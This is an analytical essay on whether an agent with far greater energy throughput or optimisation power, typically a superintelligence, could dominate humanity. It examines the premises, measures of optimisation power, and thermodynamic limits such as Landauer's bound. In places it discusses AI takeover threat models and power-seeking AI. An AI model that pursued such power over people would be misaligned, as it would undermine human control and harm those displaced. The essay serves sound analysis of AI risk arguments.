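# Energy throughput and optimisation power as reasons to expect a far more capable agent to dominate a weaker one

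## The two arguments and what each has to show

Energy throughput and optimisation power help to explain why a far more capable agent might get its way against a weaker one. Energy throughput is the energy an agent directs per unit of time, both in its own thinking and through the machines it controls. Optimisation power measures how strongly an agent steers outcomes, by how improbable it is that an outcome at least as good as the actual one, by the agent's own preferences, would have occurred without the agent.

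The energy argument is that an agent that commands more energy and matter can do more to the world. The optimisation argument is that an agent better at choosing actions will reach its goals more often, whatever resources it starts with. Either argument could fail while the other held, though they are easy to confuse because the same people are so often both clever and well supplied.

Most writers who use these arguments have a superintelligence in mind, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) much better than people at nearly all intellectual work, with humanity as the weaker party. But the reasoning would apply just as well to two armies or two species.

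### Agents, preferences and dominance

An agent is anything that picks actions in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person is an agent, and so is a chess program playing to win. The agent's preference ordering is its ranking of possible outcomes from best to worst. A ranking is enough when every action has a known result. When results are uncertain, the agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and its utility function supplies a number for each outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the utility of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by its probability:

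EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a farmer values every sack of grain equally. Maize will certainly yield 10 sacks. Wheat will yield 30 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. Wheat has the higher expected utility, 15 against 10, even though it may yield nothing. An instrumental goal is something the farmer wants because it helps achieve another goal, such as a tractor or rain, which would help grow more grain.

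Dominance is the ability to secure one's preferred outcome against another agent's opposition. It can be limited to one field or market. Its extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives a more precise test by requiring the leading agent to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

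Both arguments need a definition of "capable" that an observer could check before the contest begins. If the word means "good at getting its way", their conclusion is true by definition. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a checkable definition. He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and so on, and expressly rules out the broader sense of "achieving objectives".

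### Twenty watts and twenty terawatts

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift a small apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. Carlsmith says the human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts humanity's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of about 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. The International Energy Agency's total is 655 exajoules, or nearly 21 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). A fair round figure is 20 terawatts, which counts energy as it enters the economy. About two-thirds of it ends up as waste heat, so the useful work is much smaller.

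Humanity directs about twenty terawatts of power, enough to run a trillion human brains. The roughly eight billion brains that exist draw about 0.16 terawatts, less than one per cent of that total. Almost all of the total passes through engines, furnaces and power stations. A newly built AI, however clever, would start with a very small share of this supply, and people would control the rest.

### The energy argument

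Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

- **E1.** Changing the physical world takes work, and work takes energy.
- **E2.** An agent that directs more energy can change more of the world, and can also block or undo what a weaker opponent does.
- **E3.** A far more capable agent would come to direct more energy than a weaker one.
- **Conclusion.** A far more capable agent would be able to dominate a weaker one.

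E1 is textbook physics, and nobody in the debate contests it. But it is weaker than it looks, because the work needed to make a change has no fixed relation to how much anyone cares about the change. For example, burning a banknote takes no more energy than burning a blank slip of the same paper.

E2 has some support from decision theory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the relevant result. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent with few resources and Π₂ the set open to it with more, so that Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. Write V(π) for the expected value of following plan π. Then

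sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where "sup" is, roughly, the value of the best plan in the set. The reason is simple: whatever the agent could do before, it can still do. But the result holds only if the old plans keep their values and the extra options cost nothing, and there is no guarantee that the agent finds the best plan on its longer list. It also keeps the environment fixed. In a contest the environment includes an opponent, who may react to the other side's new options by arming, hiding or striking early. So the inequality gives E2 less help in a fight than it would give a hermit stocking a shed.

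E3 is a forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival schools of thought, reports a common reason for it: most goals a superintelligence might pursue would require abundant energy and computing infrastructure, in the extreme case all of the sun's light. That explains why such an agent would want energy, but not why it would be the one to get it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Katja Grace states the missing step, that resources would be more available to the AI because it is far more intelligent, before criticising the wider case.

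*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to show how many conditions must hold for an AI to rise from weakness to dominance. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it starts at the bottom of a population of people ranked by power from 0 to 1. It can invest its resources in better ways of taking more from others, by trade or by force. It can take from the strong only after it has taken enough from the weak, and it can start only if taking from the very weakest requires no resources. In this kind of account, the AI accumulates energy as it gains power, but it needs something else to get started. Grace's missing step suggests that this is skill, meaning what an agent adds to the result when its resources are held fixed.

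### The optimisation argument

Here the steps are different, though the conclusion is the same.

- **O1.** What happens depends on which actions agents choose, and very few of the plans open to an agent lead to outcomes that it ranks highly.
- **O2.** A far more capable agent is much better at finding those few plans, whatever means it starts with.
- **O3.** A large enough advantage in choosing outweighs a large disadvantage in means.
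- **Conclusion.** A far more capable agent would be able to dominate a weaker one.

The case for O1 rests on counting how few of the possible options achieve a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done the most to popularise the argument, illustrates it in *Optimization* (2008) with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any of the ways of arranging them would make a vehicle at all, let alone one as good. Planning is similar, since many chess moves are legal but few are winning. Yudkowsky adds that someone playing Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can be confident of losing without being able to name a single move in advance. Defenders of the optimisation argument likewise claim to know who will win, and they don't need to say how.

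O2 follows fairly directly from a definition like Carlsmith's, except for its last clause, "whatever means it starts with", which is very broad. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people's intuitions because they isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Outside such games, on this view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get large numbers of people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and no amount of private reasoning would substitute for that. Defenders can answer that a skilled agent could win authority and trust. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) makes roughly that claim when it argues that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination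 gains leverage over resources and institutions. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The agent now wins by using its skill to acquire resources, and O3 has to hold only until it has them.

O3 depends on how large an advantage is "large enough", so it needs numbers more than any other premise, but it has the fewest. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, think the advantage need not be large. They argue that groups of people have repeatedly turned fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance, and they give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Takahashi comes close to the opposite view. He gives the ability to predict other agents greater weight when the rivals control similar orders of magnitude of mass and energy, a condition that O3 does not include. Even then, he thinks a slight edge is not enough.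 Many prediction problems grow exponentially harder as the number of variables rises, so each multiplication of computing power brings only a small, roughly constant improvement. He thinks a safe lead takes orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else has, although an agent that gains a temporary lead in resources by luck might make it permanent before the others catch up.

These positions do not quite contradict each other. Anyone who expects AI to have a modest advantage needs the small-edge claim to be true, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not, because they expect the advantage to be enormous.

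O3 also requires the agent to have some minimum means of acting. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable future states an agent can reliably bring about through its actions. An agent that can set the world to any of eight equally likely states has three bits of empowerment, since 2³ = 8. An agent whose actions do nothing has zero. Empowerment describes the agent's body and surroundings, and a clumsy controller may achieve less than they allow. Together with the inequality behind E2, this makes it fairly clear that an agent's means determine how good its best available plan is, while its skill determines how close it comes to that plan. An agent that chooses poorly among many options can easily do worse than one that chooses well among a few. But even a brilliant strategist has no useful options in a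 sealed cell with no way to send a message.

### A hurricane and a switch

A hurricane is the clearest example of enormous energy with no skill. Landsea, in *How much energy does a hurricane release?*, calculates that condensing water vapour in an average storm releases heat at 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 30 times humanity's energy use. That figure overstates the storm's power, because most of the heat goes into lifting air. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel prefers to measure the power in the winds, which he puts in *The power of a hurricane* at about 3 × 10¹² watts for an average Atlantic hurricane and 3 × 10¹³ for a Pacific supertyphoon. (Landsea's figure for the winds is half Emanuel's lower one.) So the winds of an ordinary hurricane carry roughly a tenth of the power humanity uses, and those of the largest storms exceed it.

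A hurricane is a counterexample to E2 if the premise counts all energy. It releases enough energy to flatten towns, but nobody would call it dominant, because it has no preferred outcome to secure and cannot adjust when people board up their windows and drive inland. A defender can fairly object that E2 concerns only energy that an agent *directs*, and nobody directs a hurricane. But directing energy means choosing where it goes, and choosing well is a skill, so on this reading the energy argument relies on part of the optimisation argument.

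Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the opposite case, in which a single switch decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position takes very little energy, and thermodynamics requires no more waste heat than a single photon. An agent that knows about the switch and can reach it can therefore determine whether the world survives while using almost no energy.

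This too counts against E2, from the other side, since a tiny amount of energy brings about the largest change there is. If the switch controls a continent's power stations, whoever holds it directs terawatts, but this doesn't rescue the energy argument, because the high throughput comes with the victory and so cannot explain it. The example gives only limited support to the optimisation argument too, because the thought experiment stipulates that the switch is within reach and unguarded, whereas real opponents lock their control rooms. It therefore challenges the assumption in O3 that a skilled agent with few means will find some such lever, and that the weaker agent will have failed to protect it.

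### Could it win, and why would it compete?

Both arguments conclude that the stronger agent "would be able to" dominate the weaker one. Neither shows that it would have a reason to use that ability against anyone. A power station directs nothing and has no goals, and connecting it to a second one does not give it any, so more energy does not by itself create a motive.

Having a preference does not give a system the ability to satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, and treat it separately from affordances, the actions open to a system. Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A classifier trained in the standard way to match the data has no goal. If one category is artificially given double weight, the classifier has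 a preference in their sense, but it can still only sort. A utility function only ranks outcomes by number, so a castaway's may rank getting home highest even if the castaway has no way to get there.

Careful writers separate whether AI systems could overpower humanity from whether they would try. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky stipulates the motive. He supposes that for some weird reason people keep building AI systems that band together to overthrow humanity, and then asks how it would go. Carlsmith uses separate premises. He starts with the abilities, which are outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power, making plans, and understanding what power would be good for. Further premises cover whether systems with those abilities would seek power in ways nobody intended, and whether they would succeed against all of humanity. He gives each premise a probability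 conditional on the ones before. In 2021 he put the probability of all of them holding by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10. Someone could accept everything in the energy and optimisation arguments and still put the total near zero by doubting the motive.

An agent's motives also affect the contest itself. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, and neither is a hurricane. An agent that wants to stay in control will look for the weak point in each countermeasure, so a modest amount of directed energy can be harder to contain than a large amount of undirected energy.

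To show that the stronger agent would dominate the weaker one, and not just that it could, both arguments need the further premise that the weaker agent's share of the world is an obstacle to something the stronger agent wants. Different goals are not enough. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both can get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but their goals would conflict if there were too little energy to finish both projects.

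## How optimisation power is measured and why wealth blurs it

The optimisation argument compares agents by how well they choose, so it needs a way of rating choices that leaves out whatever each agent happens to own. Most discussions start from a formula that Yudkowsky published in 2008. List every outcome that could have happened and rank the list by the agent's own preferences. Find the outcome that did happen, and count it together with all those the agent likes at least as much. Then divide by the length of the list. The result is a fraction, and it is small when the agent has done well. Optimisation power is minus the logarithm of that fraction to base 2:

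OP(*x*) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as *x* ÷ all outcomes)

The unit is the bit, and one more bit means a target half the size.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several versions of the formula, gives a small example. If an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good as the one it got, so it scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one the agent got, the score is log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits.

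Counting outcomes works only if they were about equally likely to begin with. Otherwise, the fraction is replaced by the probability of doing at least this well with no agent steering. The score then measures how surprising the result would be without an agent, as Yudkowsky intended. A result that would be very unlikely by chance is good evidence that something was aiming at it.

A single result also includes luck. A blindfolded player who picks among eight equally likely outcomes gets the full 3 bits one time in eight, and averages about 1.1 bits over many picks, without any skill. Bits from independent tasks add up, so a machine scores 3 bits for solving one eight-state puzzle and 6 for solving two copies of it. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* thought it strange that a solver should become more powerful through use. He suggested separating the optimisation an agent has exerted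 on some occasion from the amount one should expect it to exert.

### Two ways to open a safe

If a safe has a six-digit code, a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, so opening it counts as 19.9 bits of optimisation. A codebreaker looks at the wear on the keys, thinks about the owner for half an hour and types in the right number. At 20 watts, her brain has used 36 kilojoules. A burglar who can't work out the code to an identical safe spends half an hour cutting through the door with a 1-kilowatt tool. This uses 1.8 megajoules (1,000 joules a second for 1,800 seconds), fifty times as much.

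If each of them wants only an open safe, they have reached the same outcome on the same list, so each scores 19.9 bits. Someone who bribed the owner's nephew to get it open would score the same, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the result came from reasoning, electricity or cash.

A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more extreme example, in which a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, so he has more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

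The economist Robin Hanson made the objection in general terms, asking what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, since those also let people reach goals that would otherwise be very unlikely. Another commenter answered that wealth is only outsourced intelligence, since anyone who buys a phone is buying the work of clever engineers. That may be true of phones, but it doesn't help measure the buyer's own intelligence.

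The same problem arises even when no money changes hands. A reader of *Optimization* guessed that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he could build some kind of motor vehicle, but that on a desert island, with the same brain, he could manage only a litter or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was partly why he wrote of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers, since a nuclear power plant takes many crews of people, an economy and a history of science. This is a reasonable description of power plants, but it attributes the bits to a whole society and leaves open how many to credit to any one member.

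### Breadth and efficiency

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, not as raw bits of optimisation power. Under this definition, an agent has to succeed at many kinds of task, and its bits have to be divided by the resources it used.

Requiring breadth rules out specialists such as Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but not rich agents, because money is useful for nearly everything. A comment under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, defines a resource as anything that can serve several goals and that, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. By that definition every resource has some breadth, and energy and money have a lot. So if anything in Yudkowsky's definition separates skill from means, it has to be dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

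He had good reason to want an allowance for resources, because without one evolution would look cleverer than human engineers. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, which are extremely improbable arrangements of matter, but it has had 3.85 billion years and, on his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same opportunity would have done overwhelmingly better.

Hanson said that simply dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense. The problem is that a random guesser's bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of tries. Someone guessing at random needs about a thousand tries to find a one-in-a-thousand result, which is worth 10 bits, and about a million tries to find a one-in-a-million result, which is worth 20 bits. The bits per try fall by a factor of 500, although the guesser is no less intelligent.

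Yudkowsky gave an example in which dividing bits by computing steps goes wrong in the other direction. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion steps, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are identical, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. Blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to gain the extra 40 bits, while the second mind needed only twice as many steps.

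Hanson wanted to use a production function, which is the economist's term for a rule that gives output in terms of all the inputs:

bits = *f*(skill, energy, computing, time, …)

With such a function, one can hold the other inputs fixed and ask how much difference skill makes, or how much energy would make up for a given lack of skill. Premise O3 of the optimisation argument is a claim about this trade-off between energy and skill. Yudkowsky replied that measuring the effect of one more unit of a resource is still a kind of division. He also thought that economists' methods suit interchangeable inputs, such as hours of computing time. Ideas mostly aren't interchangeable. A second copy of a file is of little use to someone who has the first, and it is hard to say how much an essayist has "used" by drawing on a thousand different memories.

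Hanson had the stronger argument on the narrow point. The function *f* may be hard to estimate, but it allows for diminishing returns, which a single ratio does not.

### Resources with no common unit

Any version of the division has to add up energy, time, hardware and whatever else the agent used, and these come in different units. Market prices are the obvious way to convert them, but a change in prices can then reverse the order of two agents when neither has become any cleverer. Suppose two firms solve the same problem, the first with 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and one hour on a rented processor, and the second with 2 kilowatt-hours and three hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and $2 an hour, the first firm has spent $3.00 and the second $6.20. If a cold winter pushes electricity up to $1 a kilowatt-hour, the first has spent $12 and the second $8.

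In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky objected that prices only shift the problem of judging value to the people who set them. A society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations, so we can't measure an economy's intelligence by its own prices. Prices are even less useful in the case that interests him most, an agent able to outbid everyone else, because its bids would change the prices.

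A single agent's resources can be compared on something like a common scale. Yudkowsky credits Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, with observing that a well-run agent would keep shifting computing power between tasks until no further shift raised its expected utility, so that the last unit was worth the same in every task. But an outsider can't learn much from the rate at which an agent trades one resource for another. If it would give up two units of processing for one of memory, memory may really be twice as valuable, or the agent may be half as good as it should be at using processors.

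Joules are inadequate as a common unit of resources because they leave out time, information and other people's trust. They also don't account for whether an agent can use the energy. An agent that can live on sugar, for example, may have no way to use the energy in an atomic nucleus.

Yudkowsky eventually called his division "handwaving" and fell back on a weaker idea, that one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This gives only a partial ordering, so some pairs of agents can't be ranked. If the codebreaker had needed three hours instead of half an hour, she would have used less energy than the burglar but more time, and neither would rank above the other. The order can also depend on how much of a resource the agents have. A mind that does well with a little memory might gain nothing from ten times as much, while a rival that starts badly keeps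 improving and overtakes it.

This may be enough for the optimisation argument. A comparison of skill already holds resources fixed, so it doesn't require converting between joules and hours. Both agents get the same tools and the same amount of time, and we see which does better. We have to state which tools and how much time they get.

### Rare, difficult and valuable results

Even if we ignore resources, the number of bits depends on which outcomes are listed. If the safe's owner always uses a date as his code, only about 36,500 codes are possible. The codebreaker scores 15.2 bits against a guesser who knows this habit and 19.9 against one who doesn't. Adding eight terrible outcomes to a list of eight also raises the score for second place from 2 bits to 3.

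Weighting outcomes by probability removes the padding, because outcomes that would never have happened get no weight. But someone then has to decide what would have happened by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one counts as far more bits in the desert. The commenter thinks that finding the right default is the entire problem, since it amounts to working out what makes some tasks harder than others.

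An agent can also score low while using an enormous amount of energy. If an AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip, it can never score more than about 1 bit, because luck alone would satisfy that goal half the time. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that this remains true even if the AI vaporises the coin and then encloses the sun in solar collectors to power its checks that the coin is really gone. That agent would have a vast energy throughput and might well be dangerous, but it would score lower than someone who correctly guesses a two-digit code.

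Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that, if resources don't count, the best possible optimiser is exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. Someone with no skill could try every code on the safe in 58 days, at five seconds a code. A reply in the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) is that the score applies to the complete system, including its hardware and the time it has. An AI that will be destroyed within a year gets no credit for a search that would take two. This answers the objection, but only by making the score depend on resources again.

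The bits also don't measure difficulty. A reader asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks, each requiring a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be equal. Only two such strings exist, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as a sound file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although the task is obviously harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once. For someone who tried strings at random and was told only whether each was right, the first task would be harder. He suggested asking instead how hard it is to find a method that searches the space well. That is probably closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it is a different measurement, and he gave no formula for it.

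Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *How to measure optimisation power*, argued that nobody need fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that the small gain would be due to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 99 per cent of the maximum, one bit of optimisation gets an agent at least that much, and another hundred bits can add only the last 1 per cent.

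Both seem right, and the point matters for dominance. A huge lead in bits would decide a contest only where the best plans bring much better results than ordinary ones.

All of this assumes that the agent's preferences are known. Hanson warned in a comment on *Optimization* that, without some limit on what preferences an agent might have, any behaviour would count as optimising something. Yudkowsky's rule was to attribute preferences only when they help to predict what happens next. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki entry, acknowledges that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. It gives the awkward example of a bottle cap, which keeps the water in a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise reach, but hardly anyone would say the cap is optimising.

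### Repairs to the formula

Because the 2008 formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, its scores can order choices differently from expected utility. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Choosing the middle one for certain gives a utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the best and the worst gives an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits, so an agent maximising bits would toss the coin.

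*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to bring utilities into the formula, but utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by 5 and adding 3 leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. One attempt measures every utility upwards from the worst outcome on the list, and replaces the share of outcomes at least this good with the share of default expected utility that comes from them. The score then depends on that worst outcome, even if it could never happen. With equally likely utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the best result scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible catastrophe with a utility of minus one million raises that score to 1.58 bits. An alternative that builds on work by John Wentworth converts gains in expected utility directly into bits, but then doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

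In a sequel, the same group listed six properties that a measure based on utilities ought to have. It should change smoothly, and it should not depend on the zero of the utilities or on their unit. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score for a random mixture of two actions should be the average of their scores. The group proved that the only measures with all six properties are gains in expected utility over the default, expressed in some chosen unit. If a measure must have all six, "optimisation power" therefore adds little to expected utility.

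Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops the averaging. It counts only the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have done at least as well. Someone who demolishes the house to open the safe scores no more than someone who just opens the safe door. This avoids rewarding waste, but the codebreaker and the burglar still get the same score.

More recent work tends to measure skill and means separately. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures, in bits, what an agent could reach rather than what it did reach. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single choice and is fully rational. Its power is then the base-2 logarithm of a sum over outcomes, where each outcome contributes the highest probability that any action gives it. An agent with one lever for each of two outcomes, each lever working nine times in ten, has log₂(0.9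 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits. Because the calculation assumes perfect choice, it reflects only the agent's means and not its skill.

Even the means available to agents can't always be ranked on a single scale. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about goals, one position is at least as powerful as another only if everything possible from the second is also possible from the first. Someone with a boat and someone with a car therefore can't be ranked without knowing where they want to go.

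*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models optimising power as a parameter that shifts probability from a starting distribution towards better outcomes. At 0, nothing changes. In the paper's example, a value of 1 makes the two best outcomes more likely, while at 10 only the best one becomes more likely. This is convenient for studying the effects of stronger optimisation, but the model leaves out the resources needed to increase the parameter, so money could increase it as easily as skill.

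Other papers have gone back to ratios involving physical resources, but they disagree about how energy use should affect an agent's score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates energy use to a score for behaviour, so an agent does better by using less energy. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, counts the goal-directed work an agent brings about for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. He subtracts what would have happened if the agent had been passive, so an agent gets no credit for an avalanche it only watches. But an agent can score very well by flipping one bit that starts a large machine, and the larger the machine, the higher the score. Because heavy energy use counts against an agent on the first measure but can count in its favour on Fagan's, the two could rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

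Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, separates capability, the average chance of reaching the goal across a stated range of environments, from efficiency, the amount of useful information a system learns per joule it dissipates. In his toy example, one agent learns a simple rule and another memorises a table of answers. Both are perfect in training, but over 1,000 varied environments the first scores 1.00 for capability and the second 0.54. This measure of capability comes close to putting Yudkowsky's demand for breadth into practice, though the demonstration is very small and its energy figures are theoretical minimums, not measurements. Djordjevic also accepts that physics does not supply the goal, so somebody has to choose it before scoring.

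### Two agents in one world

Most of these problems go away if the agents compete directly. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* suggests putting several optimisers in a room and seeing whose goal the room ends up satisfying. For example, agent A wants G and agent B wants H, and G and H cannot both hold. If the two agents share a world and it reliably ends up in G, A has more optimisation power.

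Ranking agents by who wins contests needs no list of outcomes and no way to convert joules into hours. It also tests what people worry about. But as the commenter saw, it rests on the hypothesis that an agent with a much higher rank wins nearly every time, even though agents of similar rank may take turns at winning. This could be false. Contests can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and then no set of scores fits the results. The winner can also depend on the setting, since a shark beats a lion at sea but loses to it on land.

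A worse problem for the optimisation argument is that the test measures dominance itself, since whichever agent gets its way counts as having more optimisation power. The claim that an agent with far more optimisation power would dominate is then true by definition.

The test also fails, again, to separate wealth from optimisation power. Suppose the safe's owner is in the room with the codebreaker and hires a guard to keep the safe shut. The codebreaker now fails, so by this test the owner has more optimisation power than she does, although he only paid a guard.

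The claim becomes falsifiable if someone first measures the agents' skill on other tasks, with equal resources, and then has them compete with unequal resources. If the more skilled agent wins with fewer resources, that is evidence for O3, and if it loses, that is evidence against O3.

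## How much energy intelligence needs

Brains and chips both use energy to think. Comparing a skilled agent that has little energy with a less skilled one that has plenty makes sense only if an agent can be skilled while using little energy. If a mind ten times as capable always needed ten times the power, two agents couldn't differ in skill without also differing in energy, and the arguments for dominance from energy throughput and from optimisation power would largely be the same.

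Physics sets a lower limit on the energy that some steps in computing need. The limit is tiny, and most of the dispute is over how close a working mind could get to it.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of memory. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so a memory cell that was equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 goes from two possible states to one.

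Physicists measure disorder by entropy, S = k ln W. Here W is the number of equally likely microscopic arrangements a system could be in, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit halves W, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. It follows that

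Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At that limit, one watt could power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, and the brain's 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10²¹.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use arbitrarily little energy if it ran slowly enough. Engineers have not yet built a practical one. Refrigerating an ordinary computer doesn't help much either, because the refrigerator uses up the energy saved by erasing bits at a lower temperature.

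Opening the six-digit safe scored 19.9 bits, and erasing that many bits takes at least 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The codebreaker's brain used 36,000 joules in her half-hour, about 6 × 10²³ times as much. It would have used nearly as much at rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks take only about 5 per cent more energy than resting.

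Among people, energy use is a very poor guide to how well someone thinks. The brains of a chess champion and a beginner both run on roughly 20 watts.

### Knowledge as a limit on control

Yudkowsky has pointed out that optimising moves disorder out of the variables an agent cares about and into ones it does not. Landauer's calculation is a small case of this. Someone who sorts a shuffled pack of cards, for example, makes the order of the cards predictable and slightly warms the room. The disorder has to go somewhere because the basic laws of physics never merge two different histories into one. If every possible shuffle ends as the same sorted pack, the differences between the shuffles must survive elsewhere, in the sorter's memory or in the motion of air molecules. A well-shuffled pack holds about 226 bits of disorder, so sorting it must produce at least 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, which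 is vastly less than the energy needed to lift a single card.

Sorting also requires looking at the cards. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much looking can help:

entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable without it + I

I is the mutual information, the number of bits the observation reveals about the state of the system. Suppose a door has a bolt that is equally likely to be open or shut, and a button that slides it to the other position. An agent who can't see the bolt gains nothing by pressing the button, since the odds stay even. One look supplies one bit, which is enough for the agent to make sure the door ends up bolted. If in bad light the agent sees the bolt's position correctly only nine times in ten, a look supplies 0.53 bits, and the agent can remove at most that much uncertainty.

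Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda (2008), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a matching bound on energy. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

W ≤ −ΔF + I × kT ln 2

where W is the work the agent can extract and −ΔF is the fall in the system's free energy, the part of its energy that is available to do work. Each bit of knowledge adds at most kT ln 2, which is what the agent must spend later to clear that bit from its memory. Nobody can run an engine on knowledge alone.

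These bounds qualify O2, the premise that a far more capable agent finds good plans whatever means it starts with, because information is one of those means. A cleverer agent can infer more from the same evidence, as the codebreaker did from the worn keys, but no agent can work out the position of a bolt if nothing it can observe depends on that position.

One bit of information can still direct the release of far more stored energy than kT ln 2. A dam holding back a million cubic metres of water, 100 metres above its turbines, could release about 10¹² joules. Choosing whether to open the gate takes one bit, for which the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The water would release more than 10³² times that energy. Even if pressing a real control button took a joule, the water would release about a trillion times as much.

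In Sagawa and Ueda's inequality, almost all the work done by water released from a dam comes from −ΔF, the energy stored when sunshine and rain raised the water into the lake. The operator's bit of information adds a negligible amount of energy, but it determines whether the water turns the turbines or floods the valley, and when. So there is no fixed ratio between the energy an agent spends on choosing and the energy its choice releases, which is the main support physics gives the optimisation argument. That support is limited, because even a brilliant operator can't release energy from an empty reservoir.

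### Is the brain already near the limit?

A mind has to make a very large number of choices, most of them about what to think next, and the hardware for this uses much more energy than the Landauer limit. How quickly AI might pull ahead of people depends partly on how much of that gap engineers could close. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, in a passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). If he is right, hardware that only matched the brain's efficiency could still be improved a great deal, and an AI that redesigned its own hardware might make those improvements quickly.

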